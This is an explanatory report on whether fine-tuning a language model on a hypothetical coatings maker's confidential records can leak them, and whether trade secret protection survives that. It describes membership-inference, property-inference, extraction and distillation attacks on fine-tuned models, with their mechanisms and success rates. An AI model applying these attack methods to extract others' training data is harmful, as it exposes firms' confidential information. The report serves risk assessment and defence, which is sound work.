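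Lu and colleagues developed in-context probing, which works without the base model. The attacker places a hint in the prompt, such as the document's answer with some words masked, and measures how much the hint raises the probability of the full answer. The hint helps less if the model trained on the document, because the model has already learned the answer. Lu and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B and two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned for two passes through medical or news data.

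| Attack | Target | AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the fifteen attacks | Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 0.72–0.78 | Not reported |
| Sliding windows | Pythia-2.8B, full fine-tuning, average of eleven datasets | 0.83–0.84 | 14.6% |
| Sliding windows | Llama-3.2-3B, full fine-tuning, one dataset | 0.94 | 46.7% |
| Sliding windows | Pythia-2.8B, LoRA, one dataset | 0.58–0.75 | 1.8–7.4% |
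| In-context probing | Three models, full fine-tuning | 0.76–0.98 | 7.0–53.8% |
| In-context probing | LoRA | 0.70–0.77 | 5.6–8.6% |

The hit rates vary too much for a single figure to describe the risk to a firm. They depend partly on how much the attacker knows. Against one Pythia model, the window attack's hit rate fell from 14.6 to 7.7 per cent when Chen and colleagues used a smaller Pythia model as the reference, and to 4.4 per cent when they used a model from another family. The hit rate also depends on the length of the text. With the right base model, it was 13.5 per cent on texts of 512 tokens but only 1.9 per cent when they cut the texts to 64 tokens. The coatings maker's one-line schedule would be hard to test for by itself, but a full-page trial report would give an attacker much more text to test.

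These attacks also generally need an unusual kind of access, to the probabilities the model assigns to a text the user supplies. A service that shows the probabilities of the words it generates doesn't necessarily show these. Ran and colleagues noted that OpenAI's and Hugging Face's services did not return the loss on a user's text. But Chen and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common program for running models on a firm's own servers, has an option that does, so the coatings maker should leave that option off.

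If a model returned only text, without probabilities, an attack would be harder but still possible. Lu and colleagues adapted their method to this case by using a second model to estimate the missing probabilities from how close the generated words are in meaning to the real ones. The adapted method reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94 on three datasets. They gave no hit rates for it, so it is unclear how far an attacker could trust a single result.

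### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA affects membership inference more than it seems to affect some forms of extraction. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned the same models on the same news articles both ways. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, their attack identified 99.0 per cent of the training texts when Llama-2 7B was fully fine-tuned, but only 17.6 per cent when it was fine-tuned with LoRA. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6 and 1.5 per cent.

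The attack looks only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. Training has little left to change where the model predicts the right word both before and after fine-tuning, but where its first choice is still wrong, training on the document will usually have made the right word more likely. The attack measures how the probability of the right word changed at each of these tokens, then divides the total of the rises by the total of the falls. If the rises far outweigh the falls, the text was probably in the training data.

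LoRA doesn't always give this much protection. On another set of news articles, the same attack identified 46.7 per cent of the training texts from a LoRA version of Llama-2. Chen and colleagues also found that their LoRA models predicted new text slightly less well than the fully fine-tuned one, so some of the apparent protection may come from the LoRA models having learned less. A firm that raised the adapter's rank to get better answers would lose some of the protection. In their tests, the hit rate rose from 1.8 per cent at rank 8 to 7.4 per cent at rank 64.

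### Why pretraining data is harder to detect

In 2024, Duan and colleagues found that membership inference attacks on large models' pretraining data often did little better than chance. These attacks struggle because pretraining datasets are vast and varied, and models are usually trained on them only once. The same factors limit memorisation of pretraining text.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found that a single exposure reveals little about whether a document was in the training data. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it provided a better reference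 than any real attacker could have. Yet for documents that the model saw only once, subtracting the reference model's score gave a hit rate of 3.8 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms, with an AUC of 0.767. A refined score raised the hit rate to 8.8 per cent.

Repetition made documents much easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted several copies of each research paper, the attack began to identify most of the papers at between four and eight copies. The coatings maker's three passes would show the model every record three times, in a dataset that is tiny by comparison. Even one pass can be enough. The attack by Ilić and colleagues identified 54.1 per cent of the training texts after a single pass of full fine-tuning on a larger GPT-2 model.

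Some early attacks on pretraining data looked successful because they were tested in a biased way. Researchers rarely knew exactly what a model had trained on, so they treated texts from before its cut-off date as training data and later texts as unseen. The two groups differed in topic and style. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple classifiers that didn't use the model could separate such groups better than the published attacks.

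The coatings maker would make the same mistake if it audited its assistant with last year's records as members and this year's as non-members. A new complaint form or product name would reveal the year, and the audit would exaggerate the leak. The company can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of records before training. Chen and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both drew their members and non-members from the same datasets, and classifiers given only the words scored close to 0.5, so this kind of bias is unlikely to explain their results.

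### Ten documents in a thousand

Even a fair test can mislead an attacker who uses it to search through many documents. Suppose a competitor has collected 1,000 documents on powder coating, ten of which the coatings maker used for fine-tuning. The competitor's attack correctly flags 10 per cent of the documents that were used and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, which are plausible rates for a LoRA adapter.

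- Of the 10 documents in the training data, the attack flags 10 × 0.10 = 1.
- Of the 990 others, it flags 990 × 0.01 = 9.9.

The competitor has about eleven flagged documents. Only one was in the training data, and the competitor cannot tell which. The attack also misses nine of the ten documents that the company used. Raising the hit rate to 50 per cent would give five correct flags, but there would still be about ten false ones.

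A lower false-alarm rate helps more. At 0.1 per cent, Ilić and colleagues' attack on the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 had a hit rate of 98.1 per cent, so the competitor would get about ten correct flags and one false one. With LoRA, the hit rate was 4.3 per cent, so the competitor would probably get no correct flags and about one false one.

The same weak attack is more useful when the competitor already has reason to suspect that a particular document was used for fine-tuning. If an unsigned trial report has a 50 per cent chance of being in the training data, a flag raises that chance to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 per cent. Without a flag, the chance falls only slightly, to about 48 per cent.

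All this assumes that the competitor knows the false-alarm rate. To set a threshold, an attacker needs similar documents that were definitely not in the training data, and few outsiders have the coatings maker's unused records. Public articles about powder coating would be a poor substitute. The unused records share the company's templates and vocabulary, so they would probably score higher than the articles, and a threshold based on the articles would flag too many of them as training data.

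### What a rival learns from a match

A rival who finds a correct match learns that the firm had a particular document and thought it worth including in the training data. That could confirm that a leaked recipe is genuine, or that the coatings maker has a certain supplier's confidential handling instructions, which might reveal where it buys its resin. A match doesn't prove that the firm uses the method described in the document. The coatings maker's 8,000 records presumably include failed trials, and a report on a schedule that left pinholes would match just as well as a report on one that worked.

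Membership inference can't reveal the contents of a document the attacker has never seen, but it can help check guesses about them. A rival who suspects a two-stage cure could write several versions of a troubleshooting note with different temperatures and see which one the model assigns the highest probability, much as token probabilities helped to pick out the true phone numbers in the Enron experiment. This is practical only if the rival can narrow the possibilities to a number small enough to test. The signal should also be weaker because the rival would have to make up the wording around the temperatures.

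A match also doesn't necessarily identify the exact document. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often misclassify records that closely resemble a training record as part of the training set. They concluded that an attack can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorised but can't reliably determine which of them were used in training. A rival may not need the exact document, since learning that the coatings maker has something very like the leaked report could be enough.

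### Evidence that a vendor used a firm's files

The same uncertainty seriously weakens an owner's attempt to prove misuse. Suppose the coatings maker suspects that its former vendor used the 8,000 records to improve a product for the whole industry. It runs a membership test on the product, and the test flags many of the records as training data. The vendor could say that it had trained on another manufacturer's notes about the same faults. Rezaei and Liu describe a similar dispute, in which an investigator presents such results to a court and the accused firm replies by showing how often the attack wrongly flags similar records.

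Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To make a convincing case, an owner has to show that the test would rarely give this result for a model that had not trained on the data. The owner can't measure this false-alarm rate without knowing what else was in the training data or being able to efficiently retrain a large model without the disputed files. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound: extracting the data itself, watermarking it before release, and planting marker texts known as canaries.

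A canary works because the owner chooses it at random. The coatings maker could write 1,000 equally plausible but meaningless batch references, put one picked at random in the records it sends to the vendor, and keep the other 999 private. If the vendor's model was not trained on the planted reference, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will give that reference a lower loss than all the others. The owner has to plant the canary before handing over the data, and a vendor that strips out batch references will also remove the canary.

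Random choice could also make ordinary records useful as evidence. Banaei and colleagues found that membership signals too weak to show whether a model trained on one document become strong when combined across many. With their ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false accusation. With a public version of the model from before that stage of training, they needed 87 pairs. The coatings maker could match similar records and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to send the vendor. If the vendor never trained on the records, those it received should score higher than their partners only about half the time. Holding back 87 records out of 8,000 would hardly affect the project. The company would still need token probabilities from the vendor's model, and a vendor accused of misusing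 data is unlikely to volunteer them, so the best time to secure that access is during contract negotiations.

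## Can know-how leak when no record is copied?

A model can disclose a process secret without repeating the wording of any training record. Someone who asks it enough questions can also estimate facts about the records as a whole, or train a rival model on its answers. These leaks are harder to prevent than copying because they come from the same learning that makes the model useful.

### When the correct answer is the secret

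Suppose the coatings maker opens its assistant to customers, and one of them asks, "Why does this coating blister on galvanised brackets?", using the wrong word for pinholes. The assistant recommends the two-stage cure, with its temperatures and times. The reply shares no sentence with any of the forty records, but it reveals the whole schedule. The customer did not attack the model, and a technician would consider the same reply a good one.

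*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, argues that such leaks follow from the purpose of fine-tuning, which is to make a model absorb what is distinctive about its training data. In the paper's example, an employee outside the personnel department learns the firm's pay policies from a model trained on personnel files. The paper points out that output filters match known patterns and can't detect whether an answer came from documents the user isn't allowed to open. Microsoft has an interest in finding other defences inadequate, because it sells a fine-tuning product based on the access rules the paper recommends, but the objection to filters is sound. The coatings maker could block any reply that contains "135 °C", but the assistant might still tell the customer to start forty degrees below a final bake of 175 °C.

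Few published tests seem to have looked for this kind of leak with factory records. The closest may be *VeriLeaky* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which used chip designs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on public examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and on 703 modules from their own research projects, some of which had led to manufactured chips. They compared the structure of the model's code with that of the originals, and used an industry tool to check whether the circuits behaved the same way. The second check could detect a design that the model had rewritten in different code.

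Up to 46.52 per cent of the generated designs were similar to the originals. This was a worst case, because the prompts repeated the instructions used in training, including the names of the modules and their connections. Some of the similarity would have arisen even without the private data, since most of the modules partly follow published designs.

To measure usefulness, Wang and colleagues gave the model looser descriptions of the same modules and counted a design as a success if it matched the in-house original at 80 per cent or more of the points the tool compared. Every success for the user was therefore also a disclosure. Training on the private modules raised the chance of at least one success in ten attempts by an average of 5.43 percentage points.

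They also tried disguising the modules before training, with a technique that makes a circuit work properly only when it receives a secret key. This reduced leakage by up to 13.84 per cent, but it also lowered the success rate by up to 10.81 per cent. According to the survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), a later project called SALAD removed sensitive designs from fine-tuned models while preserving their general ability to write Verilog. That would suit a chip company that doesn't need its model to remember particular designs, but the coatings maker wants its assistant to use the fact that it would have to remove.

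### How well fine-tuning teaches a fact

A model can leak only what it has learned, and fine-tuning is a fairly unreliable way to teach it something new. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier research in which models learned new facts slowly and sometimes began to invent others. An assistant that had half learned the cure schedule might confidently recommend the wrong temperature for the first stage, such as 150 °C. That error would keep the real temperature from a customer, but it might also ruin the customer's brackets, so weak learning limits the assistant's usefulness as well as leakage.

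Models learn a fact more strongly when the training data words it in varied ways. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models were trained on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and practical consequences.

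The models trained on repeated statements could often state a fact but not use it. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower when an answer had to solve the problem than when it only had to mention the fact. The gap was 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. Training eight times as long on the repeated statements did not consistently improve scores on questions that required applying the fact.

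Varied training examples also helped when O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 46 per cent of questions about the earlier facts if it had been trained on varied examples, compared with 1 per cent for repetitive ones. Varied examples may have helped partly because they changed the weights less, which the experiment did not control for.

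The coatings maker's forty records probably resemble the varied examples, since different engineers wrote them about different jobs. The Enron experiment did not settle whether repetition helps an attacker when the wording changes each time. The results for varied examples suggest that changes in wording may make a fact easier to retrieve with a new question, even if they make any one sentence harder to copy. A firm that adds paraphrases to its training data to improve the assistant should expect its secrets to become easier to retrieve too.

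Whether a model can produce a fact it has learned also depends on the form of the prompt. In an experiment reported in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), two copies of a small model learned the same 1,000 fictional capitals from sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." One copy had first been trained on other countries in five formats, including questions and dialogues, and the other only on statements. Both could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on five formats was right 97.7 per cent of the time. The other was never right, even after four times as much training on the new capitals.

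A firm could easily mistake such a failure for safety. In a related test, Jang and colleagues changed the end of the prompt from a colon to "is", and the share of correct capitals rose from 0.2 to 81.4 per cent. If the coatings maker types "Cure schedule, galvanised steel:" and gets nonsense, it learns little about how the assistant would answer a customer who phrased the question differently. A useful leak test needs many phrasings, including the formats of the training records.

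Training on records unrelated to a secret may also make the secret easier to retrieve. When a model practised on currencies before the same training on capitals, it averaged 94.4 per cent across two question formats it had never seen. It still averaged 68.1 per cent when the practice paired capitals with the wrong countries. So even if the coatings maker reduced its forty sensitive records to plain statements, the other 7,960, written as questions and answers, might still teach the assistant to answer questions about the sensitive ones. The experiments used small models and artificial facts, so the percentages may not carry over to a large commercial model.

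A wrong answer also doesn't show that later training has erased a fact. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model failed every question about a fact from earlier training. In the median case, the model kept about 69 per cent of the original increase in the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating the fact. They did not show that anyone could recover these facts, but a firm can't use wrong answers as proof that the facts are gone.

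Models have particular trouble combining facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97 per cent of the individual facts, but correctly answered only 4.6 to 18.2 per cent of questions that required linking facts. A model might recall which gene is active in an embryo and which drug targets that gene, yet fail when asked which drug targets genes active in an embryo.

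The model's failure to link facts gives little protection against a patient attacker, who can ask for each fact separately and combine the answers. It is more of a problem for a technician who asks a complicated question once and expects a complete reply. Dai and colleagues also raised the success rate by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2 by copying the model's internal representation of a fact from one layer to another, which shows that the model already held much of the information it needed. They chose the best layers by checking the results against the correct answers, which a thief with a copy of the weights would not have.

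### Rules that no record states

A rule such as Brown's three-week failure warning is harder to leak, because a model would first have to work it out from many records.

A fine-tuned model can sometimes reveal information that none of its training records states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed place called "City 50337". No record identified the place, but the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about its food. In another test, the model was trained only on the inputs and outputs of mathematical functions, and it could write definitions for some of them.

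The ability was unreliable, and the model failed to learn certain functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so the much stronger models of 2026 may also infer such rules more reliably. The coatings maker may still have too little data for this. The city test used about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, whereas the company's 8,000 records cover all its products and faults. But an engineer's note may state half of a rule outright, which leaves less for the model to infer.

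This makes it hard to remove a secret by deleting the records that state it. If the coatings maker deleted all forty, other records might still give parts of the schedule. One batch record might list only the total oven time, 23 minutes, and a maintenance note might give an oven setting of 135 °C for a galvanised job. A search for the full schedule would miss both, and the company has marked neither confidential.

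### Estimating facts about the whole dataset

Some confidential facts are proportions, such as the share of complaints that concern each defect. Huang and colleagues tested two ways to estimate proportions on ChatDoctor, a public collection of conversations between patients and doctors.

The simpler method requires only the ability to prompt the model. The attacker gives the model a general opening, such as a patient saying they have a medical question, and has it generate the rest of the conversation. The attacker repeats this many times and counts how many of the generated conversations have the feature of interest. Huang and colleagues used three openings, generated 2,000 conversations from each, and labeled them with GPT-4o.

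The second method uses shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data:

1. The attacker builds datasets with known proportions, for example from 20 to 80 per cent female patients, and fine-tunes several models on each.
2. The attacker generates text from every shadow model and records how often certain words appear, such as "his", "her" and "female".
3. A small prediction program learns to estimate the proportion from these word frequencies, and the attacker applies it to text from the target model.

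This attack takes far more work because the attacker must know how the firm fine-tuned its model and have comparable data. Huang and colleagues trained at least 35 shadow models for each base model they attacked.

They tried both methods on models fine-tuned on 6,500 conversations, of which 30, 50 or 70 per cent involved female patients. They also used the counting method on models fine-tuned on 50,000 conversations to estimate how many concerned each of three kinds of medical problem. The table gives the average error for Llama-3 in percentage points, with separate columns for models trained with loss on the doctors' replies alone and those trained with loss on the whole conversation.

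| Proportion and method | Replies only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Female patients, counting | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Female patients, shadow models | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Digestive disorders (true share 12.68%), counting | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mental disorders (true share 5.10%), counting | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Childbirth (true share 10.6%), counting | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Training on the replies alone made it much harder to estimate the share of female patients, because patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages. It did not hide the share of digestive disorders, which both patients and doctors mention. At the coatings maker, defects such as pinholes also appear in both the technician's report and the engineer's reply, so leaving the reports out of the loss would probably not hide how common they are.

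Limiting queries would not help much either. In one test, 500 generated conversations were enough to estimate the share of female patients with an error below 2 percentage points. That is far fewer than the 6,000 questions the coatings maker's staff might ask in a day.

### A worked example, and the error it misses

Suppose a competitor gets access to the assistant and asks it 1,000 times to write a typical customer complaint. Of the results, 127 mention pinholes. The estimated share is

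p = 127 / 1,000 = 12.7 per cent

and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one set of 1,000 to another, is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.127 × 0.873 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0105

or about one percentage point. The usual 95 per cent range is roughly two standard errors either side, from 10.6 to 14.8 per cent.

This range describes the complaints the model generates. It applies to the company's real complaints only if fine-tuning has reproduced their proportions exactly, and the base model's tendencies can prevent that. If the base model rarely mentions pinholes, the fine-tuned model may still mention them less often than the real complaints do. The true share could then be 16 per cent, well outside the competitor's range.

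The childbirth result shows that this bias can be large. The estimates were off by 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points, while the sampling error for a share of 10.6 per cent would be only about 0.4 points with 6,000 generated conversations. Before fine-tuning, only 0.28 per cent of the conversations Llama-3 produced were about childbirth. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training had discouraged the subject.

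More samples would not remove the bias, even though 100,000 invented complaints would reduce the competitor's standard error to about 0.1 percentage points. A competitor who knew the base model could give it the same request and see whether it mentions pinholes unusually often or rarely. That would suggest the direction of the bias but not its size. Even a rough estimate might be enough for a competitor that only wants to know which defect troubles the coatings maker's customers most.

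### Hiding a proportion

A firm can train a model to give a false impression of its data. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) proposed doing this after fine-tuning, which avoids changing the records or starting again. The firm chooses the proportion it wants outsiders to see, such as half the patients being female. It then generates conversations and trains the model to favour whichever kind is too rare. The researchers tested two standard techniques: DPO, which learns from pairs of outputs with one marked as better, and GRPO, which gives each output a reward and adjusts the model as it goes.

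On ChatDoctor models trained with loss on the whole conversation, the defence raised the counting method's average error from 3.5 percentage points to 17.4 with DPO and 13.6 with GRPO. An attacker who guessed 50 per cent every time would have been off by about 13 points. The models' score on medical questions stayed at 0.84.

The defence was less effective against shadow models. Their error rose from 3.3 points to 6.9 with DPO and 8.2 with GRPO, so an attacker could still do better than guessing. The defence was also weaker when the attacker used openings that the defenders had not trained on. The counting method's error then rose from 4.2 points to 11.7 with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO.

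This works for facts the model doesn't need. In their earlier paper, Huang and colleagues conceded that preventing a leak looks unrealistic when the property is closely related to what the model is meant to learn. They argued that such cases are less common in practice, because confidential properties usually have little to do with the task. A customer-service model, for example, can answer questions without knowing how much customers earn.

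That argument is less reassuring for a manufacturer. The coatings maker could use the defence to disguise how many of its complaints come from one large customer, and probably also the share that concern pinholes, since the assistant doesn't need to invent complaints in realistic proportions to give good advice on a fault. But it could not disguise the remedy for pinholes on galvanised steel in the same way, because if it trained the assistant to recommend the two-stage cure less often than its engineers do, more technicians would get worse advice.

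The company would also have to name each proportion it wanted to hide, which is difficult when it has not noticed all the patterns in its own records. Differential privacy does not solve this problem, because it limits what a model learns from any one record but still lets it learn what many records have in common.

### Training a rival model on the answers

A competitor can also copy the assistant's behavior without learning the process knowledge behind it. The competitor asks the assistant thousands of questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them, a process called distillation. The cure schedule could then pass into the competitor's model without the competitor ever seeing a company record.

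Li, Wu and colleagues tested a related method, fine-tuning new models on the data their extraction attack recovered. Where they had only part of an instruction, they asked the target model to write a complete one that fit the answer. Without this step, the new models scored an average of 4 percentage points lower.

A model trained on 9,000 maths examples from the paper's method, DDE, scored 12.53 on a standard set of school maths problems. The score was 10.99 with data from plain querying and 10.64 with data from the older DSR method. All three scores are low. Averaged over all the paper's settings, DDE's advantage was 9.41 per cent over plain querying and 11.52 per cent over DSR. These figures compare ways of collecting training data, so they don't show how close a copy came to the original model.

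For a firm, the more important finding by Li, Wu and colleagues is that exact wording mattered less for training new models than for recovering text. The new models could learn from answers that paraphrased the training data. Some models trained on examples recovered from partial instructions did better than those trained on examples recovered from complete instructions. A competitor who wants a working assistant therefore does not need verbatim copies, which are hard to extract.

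What the competitor obtains depends on the questions it asks. If it never asks about galvanised steel, its model is unlikely to learn the two-stage cure. But common coating faults are public knowledge, so the competitor could ask about each one for each type of metal. Its model would also learn the assistant's mistakes, including any invented temperatures.

A competitor with its own ovens can check those temperatures by coating and baking a few brackets, whereas the attacker in the Enron experiment had to judge guesses at phone numbers from the model's probabilities. Even an answer that described a cooler first stage but gave the wrong temperature could save the competitor much of the two years the coatings maker spent on trials.

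## Does a trade secret survive being put into a model that may reveal it?

A trade secret can survive being put into a model if everyone who can extract it has a duty to keep it confidential. It may not survive if people without that duty can also use the model, because the law does not protect information that its owner has given away or failed to guard. This could determine whether the coatings maker can sue a rival that starts using its cure schedule.

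Courts have given little direct guidance. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*, which appeared by April 2026, no known reported decision addresses whether a secret loses protection because people can obtain it by querying generative AI. In May, lawyer Jeremy Elman's *How public LLMs are reshaping trade secret law* (2026) called the challenges "largely unresolved". Legal commentary from the first half of 2026 describes no ruling on secrecy lost through a fine-tuned model's answers, so lawyers have to reason by analogy with other kinds of disclosure.

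### What counts as a trade secret

The US federal definition, in the United States Code's *Sec. 1839* (2021), covers all forms of technical and business information, including processes, methods and patterns. It sets two conditions:

- The owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret.
- The information has independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily ascertain it by proper means.

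The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 replaced a reference to "the public" with wording about people who could profit from the information. The coatings maker therefore has to consider what its competitors know or could easily find out, even if the general public knows nothing about powder coating.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for information to be a trade secret. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The directive does not specify those steps, as Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* points out. The directive's wording closely follows TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement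 on intellectual property, and many other countries apply much the same tests.

Before fine-tuning, the cure schedule easily meets both definitions. It took two years of trials to find, rivals would benefit from it, and only fourteen engineers may open the records. The directive also protects a particular combination of known elements, so the schedule qualifies even if all coatings engineers know that zinc gives off gas when heated. Moving the schedule into a model's weights doesn't take it outside the US definition, which applies however the owner stores the information.

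The company's broader know-how is harder to protect because an owner who sues has to say what the secret is. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* describes a 2025 case in which a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim that covered nearly the owner's entire business. Another appeals court ruled that year that an owner need not identify its secrets precisely before the two sides exchange evidence. In March 2026, a California court accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret but found that X.AI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'.

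A claim to "everything in our 8,000 records" would face the same objection. The company would do better to identify particular rules, but it may not have noticed all of them. Its records of failed trials may not be protected, because a New York federal court doubted in 2020 that a record of unsuccessful efforts could have independent economic value. The European Union also excludes from trade secret protection the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work. A company may therefore struggle most in court to defend the know-how that is hardest to remove from a model.

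### Monsanto and the importance of a promise

US courts often start from the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. The law allowed the agency to use some of that data when considering rivals' applications, and to publish some of it. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation.

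The Court accepted that a trade secret can be property, but said that owners lose their right to it if they disclose it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. It then reached different results for different periods, depending on what Monsanto could expect under the law when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Whether use or disclosure could be a taking |
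|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An explicit guarantee for data that Monsanto had marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the payment scheme did not make up the loss |
| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, on terms that Monsanto knew | No, if the agency kept to those terms |

The case concerned the government's duty under the US Constitution to pay for property. It relied on Missouri's trade secret law and came more than thirty years before Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, so it doesn't settle what counts as a reasonable measure under that Act. But it shows how much can depend on the recipient's promise, since the same company gave similar data to the same agency throughout.

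### Trinidad and Heppner

In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Rebecca Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, applied the *Monsanto* rule to information shared with a chatbot. Trinidad claimed that OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" she had developed using ChatGPT. The court dismissed her claim because she had not alleged that she took reasonable measures to keep them secret and had shared them with OpenAI by using its product.

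Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of her output, and that the terms were unfair and left her no choice. The court answered that owning information does not make it secret, and that she had consented to disclosure by accepting the terms, whether or not a court would enforce that consent as a contract. The court did not need to decide whether ChatGPT had ever repeated her ideas to another user, because sharing them with OpenAI was enough to end their secrecy.

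The case is a weak precedent for a firm that has negotiated a contract with an AI company. Trinidad represented herself, used a consumer account and described her secrets only in general terms. She did not claim that OpenAI had promised her confidentiality. Foley Hoag notes that many business versions of AI products include such a promise.

Bradley Heppner, a former executive charged with fraud, used Claude on his own initiative to prepare reports about his defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the documents did not qualify for legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications between clients and their lawyers out of evidence.

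One of his reasons was that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' prompts and Claude's answers, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. A trade secret defendant could cite this reasoning against a firm whose engineers had used Claude under the same consumer terms.

It has less force elsewhere. Rakoff wrote that the privilege claim would fail just because Claude is not an attorney, so the result did not depend on the privacy policy. Courts also interpret privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them, whereas trade secret law requires the owner to take reasonable precautions. Subject to Inquiry's *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) notes that the opinion does not address secure business systems used at a lawyer's direction. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal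 Defendant's Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* says the judge did not consider the effect of opting out of training.

The legal site Lawfare criticised Rakoff for giving the privacy policy too much weight. Companies already store privileged documents with cloud providers without waiving privilege, as long as the service supports legal work and the provider takes reasonable steps to keep the documents confidential. A firm that sends trade secrets to a vendor under similar conditions can make a similar argument.

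### The fine-tuning vendor

The coatings maker first discloses its schedule when it sends all 8,000 records to the fine-tuning vendor. If the vendor has agreed to keep them confidential, the disclosure resembles those in the middle period in *Monsanto*, and the schedule should remain a trade secret because one vendor's knowledge does not make it generally known in the industry.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has published some of the most specific official guidance on this point. In March 2025 it added advice on generative AI to its non-binding *Management Guidelines for Trade Secrets* (2003). According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Hattori, Karakawa et al., 2026), under the guidelines, entering secrets into an outside AI service does not in itself end protection if the contract guarantees that the provider won't train on them. Protection is in doubt if the service does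 train on them and could reveal them to other customers, because the owner then seems not to have intended to keep them secret.

A standard promise not to train on customer data doesn't quite fit, because the coatings maker is paying the vendor to train on its data. The contract should allow training only for the company's own model and bind any supplier that hosts the base model. It should also treat the adapter and the model's test answers as confidential, since they may contain the schedule. A fixed end date for the duty of confidence would be risky. Under the 1978 rules, Monsanto knew that its exclusive use of certain data would end after ten years, so it could not complain when the agency used the data afterward.

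The company also has to check what the vendor does. Hattori and colleagues cite a survey in which only 44.9 per cent of companies knew how their direct business partners managed secrets.

### Is an enterprise licence enough?

Instead of hiring a specialist vendor, the coatings maker might use a large AI company's business service under its standard enterprise licence. IPWatchdog says there is a good argument that such a licence is a reasonable measure. Its example is Anthropic's commercial terms, which it says forbid Anthropic to train on customer data or disclose it to third parties. These terms work much like a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as reasonable. Independent audits of the provider's security would also help the coatings maker's case.

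No court had decided the point, however, and IPWatchdog doubts that a licence alone is enough. Courts would probably also ask which employees could use the system, what the firm allowed them to enter and whether it had trained them. An opponent could point out that Anthropic keeps some information to detect misuse, even under its strictest retention terms. Anthropic's 30-day retention for Fable may have made that argument easier to make. But a provider that keeps records under a duty of confidence has not made them public. Retention increases the damage a breach could do, so it seems to justify extra precautions more than treating the secret as lost.

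Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), by two authors from the law firm Venable, takes a much stricter view, arguing that secrecy is lost when information becomes part of a system designed to retain and reuse it, because nobody can reliably remove it. It cites *Waymo v. Uber*, in which a court treated the possible spread of Waymo's designs through Uber's engineering work as irreparable harm. It also cites a Federal Trade Commission order that made the photo company Everalbum delete models trained on improperly obtained biometric data.

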